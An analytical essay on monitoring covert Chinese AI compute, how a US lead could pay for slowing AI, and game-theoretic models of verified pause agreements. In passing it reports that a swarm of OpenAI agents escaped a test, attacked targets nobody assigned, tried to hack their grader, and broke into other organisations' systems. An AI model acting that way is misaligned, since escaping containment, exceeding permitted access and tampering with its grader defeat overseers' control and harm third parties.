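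Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's researchers judged from a satellite image taken on 18 August 2026 that one building was running, because the structure was complete and some of the cooling fans showed the coloured blur of moving blades (Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*). The whole site has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

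Estimating a data center's compute from its power requires knowing which chips it uses. Epoch believes Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips. By Parshall's figures, 170 megawatts could run about 133,000 H100s, or the equivalent of nearly 260,000 using chips from one of Nvidia's efficient Blackwell systems. A building full of smuggled Blackwell chips could have three times the estimated compute and look much the same from space.

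Satellite images give the longest warning of any method, because construction is visible from the start. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. But the warning is only about capacity, and it gets weaker as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare what an observer would see at different sizes:

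| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible | Chance of finding it if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Close to none |

The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single test of a computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they have sharper images and other evidence.

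### Electricity, and ways to hide from it

Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. In Parshall's example, a group of 16 chips draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American homes. The chips draw that power day and night, while a typical business's average use is only about half its peak. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at roughly 4,000 sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The power company compared the electricity it sent down each line with the amount its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

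But this method needs the power company's own data. China is unlikely to give the United States such records except under an agreement, so the method is better suited to verifying an agreement than to monitoring China without one. Chips are also harder to detect when they share a meter with a much larger customer. Parshall counts about fifty industrial sites in the United States, mostly refineries, steel mills and chemical works, that use enough power to conceal 20,000 chips.

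A government could also power a data center off the grid. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce at least that much. A government could also put the chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that this is technically feasible for 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that chips in a large training run currently need a lot of repair by hand, which is extremely difficult under water. The best chance of noticing such a site would be during construction, because few factories make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions.

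### Released models and customer accounts

Testing a model shows what it can do, which chip counts and satellite images can only suggest. But the results come late, because a developer may keep a model for months before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and the testers then need time. In *Red Lines*, a June report for the think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) complained that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months after the technical work was ready or the model was out. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute were much faster in July, publishing a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 within about a week.

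Remler also thinks testers are wrong to concentrate on the gap between American and Chinese models. A Chinese model that can run a cyberattack by itself is a threat whether or not an American model is better, and a government that follows rankings will become complacent when its lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. This is right for a danger like hacking, but the gap still matters to anyone deciding whether there is time to pause, so both the gap and what each model can do need measuring.

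American companies' account records can provide earlier clues. When a Chinese developer sends Claude millions of requests about one subject, the requests reveal which skill the developer wants its next model to have, possibly before that model exists. But Anthropic did not publish its May to July figures until September, and it sees only developers that use its products. A rival that trains on its own data, or with open-weight models it runs itself, does not appear in those records.

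### Papers, purchases and spies

Chinese developers still publish a good deal about their models. When Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5 in February 2026, outsiders learned that it had 744 billion parameters and was compatible with Huawei chips. China's internet regulator also keeps a register of AI products offered to the public, according to Remler. Neither the developers' publications nor the register covers models that a company or the army keeps for itself.

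Purchases can reveal some of those users. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) maps Chinese data centres and the organisations behind them. Strider, which sells this kind of intelligence, counts more than 250 AI data centres in the national network and 856 organisations, many with military or defence-industry ties. Such a map shows who is involved but gives little indication of how good their models are, and it can miss changes that have not yet appeared in tenders or company filings.

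Hiring is a less developed source of information. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include monitoring where AI researchers work. If a group of well-known researchers changed employers and stopped publishing, the reason would be worth investigating, but it could easily be innocent, and it might take a year for anyone to notice the change.

Only spies, intercepted messages or leaks are likely to reveal a secret model, a new training method or a decision to start a secret project. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay mainly about American companies, lists the usual reasons to think such a project would be discovered. The more important it is and the more people know of it, the greater the risk that somebody talks, and foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway. Outsiders can't say how quickly agencies would do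 so, since they don't publish their successes. An agency with a good source can still be wrong, as the CIA was about the Bitterfeld plant.

### The odds of finding a hidden project

Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that observers cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They use chip records to estimate an upper limit on the size of a secret project. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million, which a secret project could not easily exceed. Epoch has located far fewer chips than it has traced to owners. The sites it has identified contain only 15 percent of the total, partly because it has looked only for large sites.

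The AI Futures Project has published the most specific estimate, for a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. The estimate assumes that China starts competently diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out its side well. Under those conditions, the forecasters are 80 percent confident that China would end up with between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which reflects the much larger stock of chips the scenario assumes by then. That figure doesn't account for the chance of discovering the covert project later. The forecasters say they disagreed about this part and remain very uncertain.

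The same percentages of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. Even the low end would be enough, according to Parshall, to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. Two of the international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten examine would forbid larger runs.

None of this gives the probability of finding a covert Chinese project within a given number of months, which is what a cautious leader most needs to know. Parshall comes closest, estimating how many buildings inspectors would have to visit for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site in a hidden network. In many of his scenarios, the number is similar to the roughly 30,000 that America's workplace safety agency now inspects each year. But he assumes inspectors have access to the buildings and the grid data, and he studied the American grid, not the Chinese one.

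He also aims to find the network within two years, because a training run that took longer would be overtaken by one started later with better chips and methods. Two years is far too slow by Gan's standard, since a leader that has paused may have only a few months to discover cheating. But Gan assumes the follower has a whole country's research compute. A follower using only a hidden network of 20,000 chips would progress much more slowly, so the leader would have longer to find it.

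### Progress without new buildings

Satellites and customs offices can't detect a better training method, because it needs no new chips and draws no extra power. According to the figure Parshall uses, better algorithms currently cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. If a rival's methods were a year better than analysts believed, the effect would be the same as tripling its chips. That is slightly more than the difference between the lowest and highest figures in ChinaTalk's range.

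Distributed training causes a different problem, because it lets developers train models without the large data centres that satellites can easily find. Normally, all the chips in a training run exchange updates after every batch of data, so developers put them in one place. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others. In early 2025 Google DeepMind reported a version that needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth for models with billions of parameters. Import AI (2025) observed that this breaks an assumption behind much AI policy, which relies on watching large data centres.

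For example, a developer could divide 20,000 H100s among 20 sites of one megawatt each. Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide are at least that big, and they have no distinctive cooling. The main drawback is that every site needs enough memory for the entire model, so a developer with small sites would have to train a smaller model for longer. In Parshall's simulations, splitting a run adds little to the compute it needs unless the sites are many, short of memory and slowly connected, but nobody knows how much it would add at the frontier. The developer would still have to obtain the chips, so distributed training makes chip records more important.

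### Who is watching, and what they share

In March 2026 ODNI, the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, published their yearly overview, the *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the assessment gives AI far more space than the previous two did and calls China "the most capable competitor". The 2025 edition stressed Beijing's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030, while the new one emphasises how widely China is adopting AI at home and abroad, helped by its talent, data and government funding. The article mentions no estimate of China's computing power or of how far behind its models are.

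The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 was more urgent but mostly advice to businesses. It told boards and executives to make sure their defences would work in a real attack. Officials told Axios that the rapid rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the timing.

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI share enough information to publish joint tests, but Remler describes cooperation among allies on Chinese AI as generally limited and improvised. He wants the State Department to hold monthly meetings with a core group of allies, and the Energy Department to test Chinese models in secret. He also wants the Commerce Department to report on China's AI industry twice a year and publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each important Chinese release. If the core group were limited to the Five Eyes, it would leave out Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, on which the supply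 of advanced chips depends, and Malaysia, where many of the rented and missing chips seem to have gone.

IFP focuses more on secret intelligence. It wants the NSA, CIA and FBI to set up a joint centre to study Chinese technology. Its targets would include AI executives, lead researchers, regulators and laboratories' computer systems. Analysts would have access to all the raw intelligence and produce "indications and warning" reports, which armies use to predict attacks. IFP also recommends tracking foreign compute as the agencies already track nuclear material, by combining reports from spies, intercepted messages, infrared images and chip supply records. For CAISI, it recommends 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, suggested $50 million to $100 million.

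A joint organisation would stop one agency from withholding evidence that another needs. But its analysts might settle on one view too early, so separate estimates from CAISI, the British institute and groups like Epoch would still be valuable.

### Which warning should lead to what

Better monitoring achieves little if nobody has decided what to do with the results. IFP says that the American government and AI companies have not agreed on any guidelines for a sudden acceleration in AI capabilities. It wants CAISI to write some, with thresholds that would trigger a response. Remler argues that the important question is whether Chinese systems cross particular capability thresholds. But his six recommendations are mostly about learning what those systems can do, and none ties a specific capability to a specific response. Governments may have secret plans for how to respond.

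A sensible scheme would match the cost of the response to the strength of the evidence, perhaps like this:

| Warning sign | When it would appear | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A large data centre under construction | Up to two years before it runs | Revise forecasts and find out where the chips come from |
| Trade records that don't match | Months or years after the chips moved | Investigate sellers and tighten licences |
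| Mass copying of one skill from American models | Possibly before a rival's model has the skill | Block the accounts and warn likely victims |
| A released model with a new hacking ability | Days or weeks after release | Repair software quickly and brief allies |
| A report of a secret model close to the leader's | Unknown | Look for separate confirmation, then end any pause or confront the rival |

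The responses in the first four rows would do little harm if the warning turned out to be false. IFP already recommends something similar for hacking. It expected Chinese organisations to have a model like Mythos by the end of 2026 and advised American agencies to plan for that.

The last row is much harder to assess. A government could lose the time it needs by waiting for certainty, but if it acts on every alarm, it will act on many false ones. The air force could tolerate 111 false alerts before the Soviet bomb because checking one only meant sending another plane. With current methods, analysts also couldn't say with any confidence that China was likely to reach AGI first, which is the condition Jacob Stokes reportedly set for considering strikes on its data centres.

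## Using a lead to slow down or to negotiate

Many people who fear powerful AI want the leading country to use its lead for safety, by slowing down, checking that its systems are under control, and moving on before anyone overtakes it. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would leave a margin of error in the most dangerous period, and that it was the only realistic path to an international regime that could stop superintelligence from spreading. Amodei has since proposed a rule for the first use and listed possible agreements with China for the second.

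### Amodei's rule

Amodei thinks that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act for long by themselves, and researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. By September 2026 two things had convinced him that it did make sense. AI was helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test that summer, attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He believes that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to make their models reliably do what they intend. He proposes three steps:

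- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside specialists roughly the access an employee has, so that they can examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for others.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support.
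- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In the second step, as Bauschard summarises it, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead over Chinese projects, because slowing by more could let those projects pull ahead. A longer lead therefore allows a longer delay, which gives someone who cares only about safety a reason to support export controls. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, observed that safety and export controls had become "the same agenda".

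In November, Amodei (2026) outlined American legislation for the second step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones. He still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responds to the worry about China by saying that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he asks Congress for three bills on chips to protect that lead.

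### How much delay a lead can pay for

The rule may not give Amodei the one or two years he hopes for. The lead in public models is four to eight months. If Chinese developers' own research is about a third as fast as the Americans', a six-month lead would allow a complete halt of only eight or nine months.

Slowing down is a better use of a lead than halting, and the rule seems too strict about it. Suppose a follower starts six units behind a leader that moves one unit a month, and keeps up by doing a third of the work itself and copying the rest. If dangerous capability is 12 units ahead of the leader, the leader reaches it in 12 months at full speed or 24 at half speed. Slowing down therefore gains the leader a year, twice its original lead, and it is still in front when it arrives. But by then the gap has shrunk to less than two units, so a leader that found something alarming could halt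 for only about four months before the follower caught up.

A leader can slow down only so far. If it advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research, the follower eventually overtakes it unless the leader finishes first. In Gan's full model, a leader that puts 0.5 percent of its compute into capability research is overtaken after about 20 months. With 0.85 percent, it reaches the end of the scale in month 46.9, just as the follower catches up. Gan's follower is weak, and both percentages would be higher with a stronger one.

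Parrack argues that America's compute advantage gives it room to slow down. He estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. An American laboratory that had used up part of its lead could therefore match its rival's speed with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security. He also doubts that racing is as fast as it looks. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of those delays.

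The comparison assumes that China's compute stays divided among competing companies. If Beijing pooled it while American companies kept competing, the American advantage over the pooled project would be smaller. Parrack considers this objection, along with the possibility that export controls fail while America slows down. He also warns that American laboratories are not on track to keep out a determined state attacker, so some of the time gained would have to go to improving security.

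A newsletter essay, *America First*, goes further and suggests that an American slowdown might not shrink the American lead, because Chinese progress may depend on public American models. If so, slower frontier releases would slow everyone. The essay presents this as speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. In Gan's example, spillover supplies four-fifths of the follower's initial progress, so a slowdown by the leader would also slow the follower, but the idea fails if the true share is much lower.

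### Slowdowns that raise the total risk

A country can keep its lead and still make the world less safe. Gan compares several rules that a leader might impose on its own companies while the follower races. The first column of figures covers the case where the country that finishes first can end the danger from the other, and the second covers the case where it can't.

| What the leader does | Risk of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | If it does not |
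|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Holds its own monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Does its research with a model some months old | 87% | 97% |
| Moves compute from customers to safety, without slowing | 57% | 99% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute and gives safety 25% | 41% | 86% |

Ignoring the follower, the ceiling cuts the leader's own risk from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the older model cuts it to 68 percent. But both slow the leader most near the end, when AI does much of the research and the systems are most dangerous. The follower, which learns about safety half as fast as the leader, then catches up at high capability. A steady limit on research compute spreads the delay over the whole period and works much better.

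This is awkward for Amodei because his waiting period, like Gan's older model, makes researchers use an earlier AI to build the next one. Gan's calculation doesn't show that 60 to 90 days would have the same effect, and the result reverses slightly in the last column, but it does suggest that a waiting period imposed only on American companies could backfire. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on research compute for other reasons. The group explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that with today's methods of assessing risk, officials could hardly avoid contested judgement calls about which models to block. Amodei had objected in September that companies can more easily game limits on ingredients such as compute. Gan's results favour the cap, though they assume that companies comply.

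The fourth row deserves more attention because a leader that moves compute from its customers to safety research gives up revenue without reducing its lead.

### Does a lead make developers careful?

So far we have assumed that the leader wants to be careful. Economists and philosophers have also asked whether a developer would be careful if it were free to choose.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill after subtracting its precautions. Its AI is safe with a probability equal to its level of precaution, s. When all the teams know one another's skill, the strongest team chooses

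s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is its lead in skill over the second team, and e is enmity, meaning how bad a team considers a rival's safe victory. At e = 0 the team is as happy with the rival's victory as with its own, and at e = 1 the rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the leader were any more careful than this, the second team would find it worthwhile to drop enough precautions to win.

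A lead of 0.3 between bitter enemies therefore produces precautions of only 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls by half, the same lead produces precautions of 0.6 and a 40 percent chance. This supports Amodei's belief that a clear leader can be more careful than one in an even race. But hostility reduces the caution that a lead produces, so a government that widens its lead by a fifth with measures that raise enmity by a quarter ends up slightly less careful than before.

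The three also found, to their surprise, that disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about their own and others' skill. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) qualify this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, finding that rivals cut more corners when they discover they are close together and fewer when they discover they are far apart. They also find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small advantage is enough to win it. Good intelligence about a rival a few months behind could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the leader regards a few months as close.

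In both models, each side makes one decision. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can instead change speed whenever they like. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, slower than the fastest rate at which capability can advance. Whenever the leading company's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

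If racing is only slightly dangerous, both companies race. If it is very dangerous, racing cannot last, and the leader gets a chosen distance ahead of safety, then waits until either safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can sustain itself, so whether both companies race or the leader holds back depends on what each expects of the other. The follower always races until it catches up with the leader.

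Some arithmetic shows what "dangerous" means here. The two companies prefer moving together at the pace of safety to racing for ever only if the yearly risk from racing exceeds

(1 − g) × (α − β)

where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If safety advances at half speed and joint progress raises profits by 20 percent a year, the threshold is a 10 percent risk of disaster each year. A company that thought the risk was 5 percent would rather race, although most people would find a 5 percent yearly chance of catastrophe intolerable. The companies in this model care only about their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that counting the harm to everyone else would make restraint easier to sustain.

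Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens when a company can hide a new model before releasing it. The longer it can hide the model, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break a tacit truce. They write about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The public waited about three and a half months for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, so the delay is not trivial even in a country whose companies publish a lot about their work.

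### Are leads ever spent?

In the models, a leader can be careful, but critics doubt that a real one will be. *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes the company's plan as a race for a lead over China, after which it will "maybe briefly slow down". Critics suspect that a leader will always consider its lead too small to risk slowing down. Amodei conceded in November that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set an example of safety, and that it could set much of that example from second place.

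Anthropic's own first step towards a speed limit gives the critics plenty of material. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed one round of pretraining, the basic stage of training, by six weeks. Lifland estimates the median effect of each measure:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
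|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities in general | |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide margins of error, and the last row generously applies the wait to every small improvement. Even so, Anthropic's voluntary measures would delay the most powerful systems by about a month at most, while the law it proposes could use up most of a five-month lead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He compares AI developers to someone driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour. He first described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50, but changed that to 85 after seeing the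 number. If six more generations of models separate today's systems from the critical ones, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to 84 days.

There are a few counterexamples. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, which sacrificed sales. But its employees kept access to the model, so the company gave up part of its commercial lead and probably none of its research lead. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after its agents had already broken into other organisations' systems.

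"Never" is therefore too strong, but leaders have so far used very little of their lead to slow down or negotiate. This is largely because no single developer controls the national lead. American developers may be months ahead of China, but they are often only weeks ahead of one another, so a company that stops for three months would fall behind an American competitor long before a Chinese one. Amodei's second step would address this by binding all of them at once. It needs the government's help, partly because competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, add that the industry has not agreed on what "paced" development means, and that almost as much risk remains if one major developer refuses to take part. In September they judged that Trump was not interested and that Congress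 was unlikely to act in time.

### Bargaining from ahead

Instead of using its lead to slow down alone, a country can try to persuade its rival to slow down too. Anthropic argues that such talks go best from a position of strength, and that a lead of 12 to 24 months would make it easier to engage Chinese experts on safety. Bessent believes China is talking only because America is ahead. But Ding thinks the chip controls that protect the lead undermine cooperation, and Beijing has at least acted as if he were right. It rejected Amodei's proposal, which Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, attributes partly to fierce opposition to any attempt to contain China's economy. Singer thinks this position may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, an accident in a Chinese laboratory would help the talks more than extending the American lead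 by six months.

Gan's model of an agreement, which the next part explains, suggests that both sides of this argument are partly right. A lead helps in a negotiation when it gives the leader time to respond to cheating, but not when it persuades the follower that it has already lost, because the follower also considers what it would get if the talks failed. In the main example, each country expects half the control over the future if they race, and an agreement to pause can hold for almost 19 months. If the leader expects 55 percent, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from cheating, and the agreement can hold for under 11 months. At 60 percent, it can hold for less than three months.

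Parekh lists four potential agreements from Amodei's September essay, from easiest to hardest. A ban on using AI for biological weapons looks feasible. Testing models before release, under a global standards body, is possible but would be hard to enforce. A speed limit on AI that improves itself, modeled on the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), is just on the edge of possible. A full pause is unlikely in the near future.

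The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited missile launchers, which each country could count with its own satellites, so neither had to admit inspectors. That makes SALT a discouraging comparison for AI, because satellites cannot measure how fast a model improves its successor.

### Plan A and the price of deterrence

Lifland thinks pacing within a lead is inadequate. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead. The group wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the group's fallback, which it calls Plan B, is for America to resume as slowly as it can without losing, while working to slow China down.

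Plan A is the agreement it hopes for. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 at about the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute and opens its research to the other, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only at audited sites.

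In Gan's example, a 12-month joint pause is barely safer than a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with a total risk of 27 percent instead of 29. But the leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead, while the two countries together can pause for longer, which cuts the risk to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. These figures again assume that whoever finishes first ends the danger. Otherwise, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

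The difficulty is that each country would do better still if the other paused and it didn't. Gan gives every outcome a value, the same for both countries:

- C = 2.5 if both pause;
- B = 3.2 for a country that advances in secret and gets away with it;
- N = 1.0 if there is no agreement and both race;
- 0.6 for a country that waits while its rival advances.

A country caught cheating in time ends up in the open race, with 1.0. Monitoring deters cheating if the gamble between 3.2 and 1.0 is worth no more than the certain 2.5. But both countries must pay for the monitoring, and neither will pay more than it gains by cooperating, which is 1.5. The agreement can hold only if some level of monitoring, m, satisfies both conditions:

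ln[(B − N) / (C − N)] / w ≤ m ≤ (C − N) / k

Here m is the expected number of times a month that monitors would detect a secret project if one existed, w is the response window in months, and k, which Gan sets at 27, is the cost to each country of one unit of monitoring. With his numbers, the left side is 0.383/w and the right side is 0.056.

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, and deterrence requires a monitoring level of 0.032, well within what both countries will pay for. As compute grows, the window shrinks and the required level rises. It reaches the most the countries will pay for in month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months. After 24 months the window is 5.74 months and the required level is 0.067, which inspectors could still achieve but neither country would pay for.

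| Change to the example | Month until which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified, equal safety research in both countries | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Cannot begin |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Equal rivals, with a 12-month lead decisive | 12.4 |
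| Equal rivals, with a six-month lead decisive | Cannot begin |

Equal safety research helps because the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader. This makes the pause safer for both, so each has more to lose by ending it. Cheaper monitoring helps more. The figure of 31.8 is the point at which Gan's 36-month pause is so close to its end that cheating would no longer be worthwhile. In a longer pause, his equations put the limit at about month 36, or roughly month 42 with equal safety research. Both fall short of the 60 months that Plan A's pause lasts.

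Plan A's terms may make this harder. If each country's research is open to the other, cheating is easier to see, but the follower will also learn most of what the leader knows. The two will become near equals, which removes the head start that leaves time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, equal rivals have the shortest windows, and if a six-month lead would be decisive between them, no affordable monitoring is enough even on the first day.

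Gan chose these values rather than estimating them, so month 18.9 is not a forecast, but some of the weaknesses don't depend on the exact numbers. Deterrence in his sense means that a country doesn't gain on average by cheating, and at the minimum level of monitoring a secret project still succeeds 68 percent of the time. A government would probably want better odds. Cutting the project's chance of success to one in ten at the start of the pause would require a monitoring level of about 0.19, roughly three and a half times the highest level either country would accept.

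The threat to restart must also be believable. A more dangerous race is a better reason to agree, but it also makes the threat less believable. When Gan replaces his mild risks with the 80 percent risk of his racing scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer cheating by joining the race, so the threat doesn't deter a follower that knows this. The threat works only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough. The agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

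Racing is also a stable outcome in Gan's game, however much monitoring costs. The two countries might therefore fail to reach an agreement even when his conditions make one possible.

### Inspections that expose secrets

Inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model can usually learn other things too, such as how the owner connects its chips, which methods it uses and where its security is weak. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Gan's game leaves this problem out and counts only the resources spent on monitoring.

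With a 12-month window, monitoring Gan's agreement costs 27 units, and the agreement becomes impossible if that cost rises above 47. If a country also expected to lose secrets worth three-quarters of its inspection budget, the total would pass that limit and there would be no agreement. The leader has more secrets to lose, and inspections could also increase spillover, which would shorten the follower's catch-up time. China has its own reason to refuse, since a foreign government that knew the location of every Chinese AI chip would have a list of targets.

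A partial answer is to give inspectors broad access but tightly limit what they can report. Embedded evaluators are a small test of this. Those at Anthropic can publish their findings without the company's editorial control, although the company can remove some confidential material. The evaluators may say publicly when a removal mattered. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors work inside the institutions they oversee. But banks and their supervisors answer to the same courts, unlike Chinese and American laboratories. Leicht and Singer say the science of verification is at an early stage and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

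Detecting violations would not be enough on its own. Gan draws on a 1989 American assessment of nuclear verification, which separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. Most proposals for AI concentrate on collecting information. Judging whether a violation matters may be harder, because a few thousand undeclared chips could be evidence of a secret project or just of poor record-keeping.

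### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI could be a grave danger to humanity. AI Impacts, a research group, asks on its blog what stops them from agreeing to pause and asking China's leader to join. Much of the answer is that company heads can't bind governments, and that the US and Chinese governments have only begun to talk about the subject.

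At a summit in Britain in November 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of AI. Officials from the two countries held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side gave up little by agreeing to this, and neither can check whether the other complies.

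Pressure for firmer measures came from inside the AI companies in 2026. In June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic was urging its rivals to pursue an unprecedented AI arms control regime. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai took the company's proposal for a pause seriously but noted its strict limitations. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

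Amodei credits the White House with taking steps to set up a hotline on which the two countries can report incidents, in addition to the dialogue and safety channel agreed at the Washington summit in September. A hotline could be valuable if a swarm of agents like OpenAI's got loose and the other government had to decide quickly whether it was under attack. It does not limit what either country builds, and each government learns only what the other chooses to report. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed the first SALT agreements.

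IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for a sudden acceleration in AI, and to prepare verification measures before anyone needs them. Countries with national AI institutes would work on the same problems in parallel. The request is modest enough for both governments to accept without trusting each other, and it would help with any of the more ambitious agreements. However, the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and a new quarrel over chips could end the dialogue before it produces an agreement to verify.
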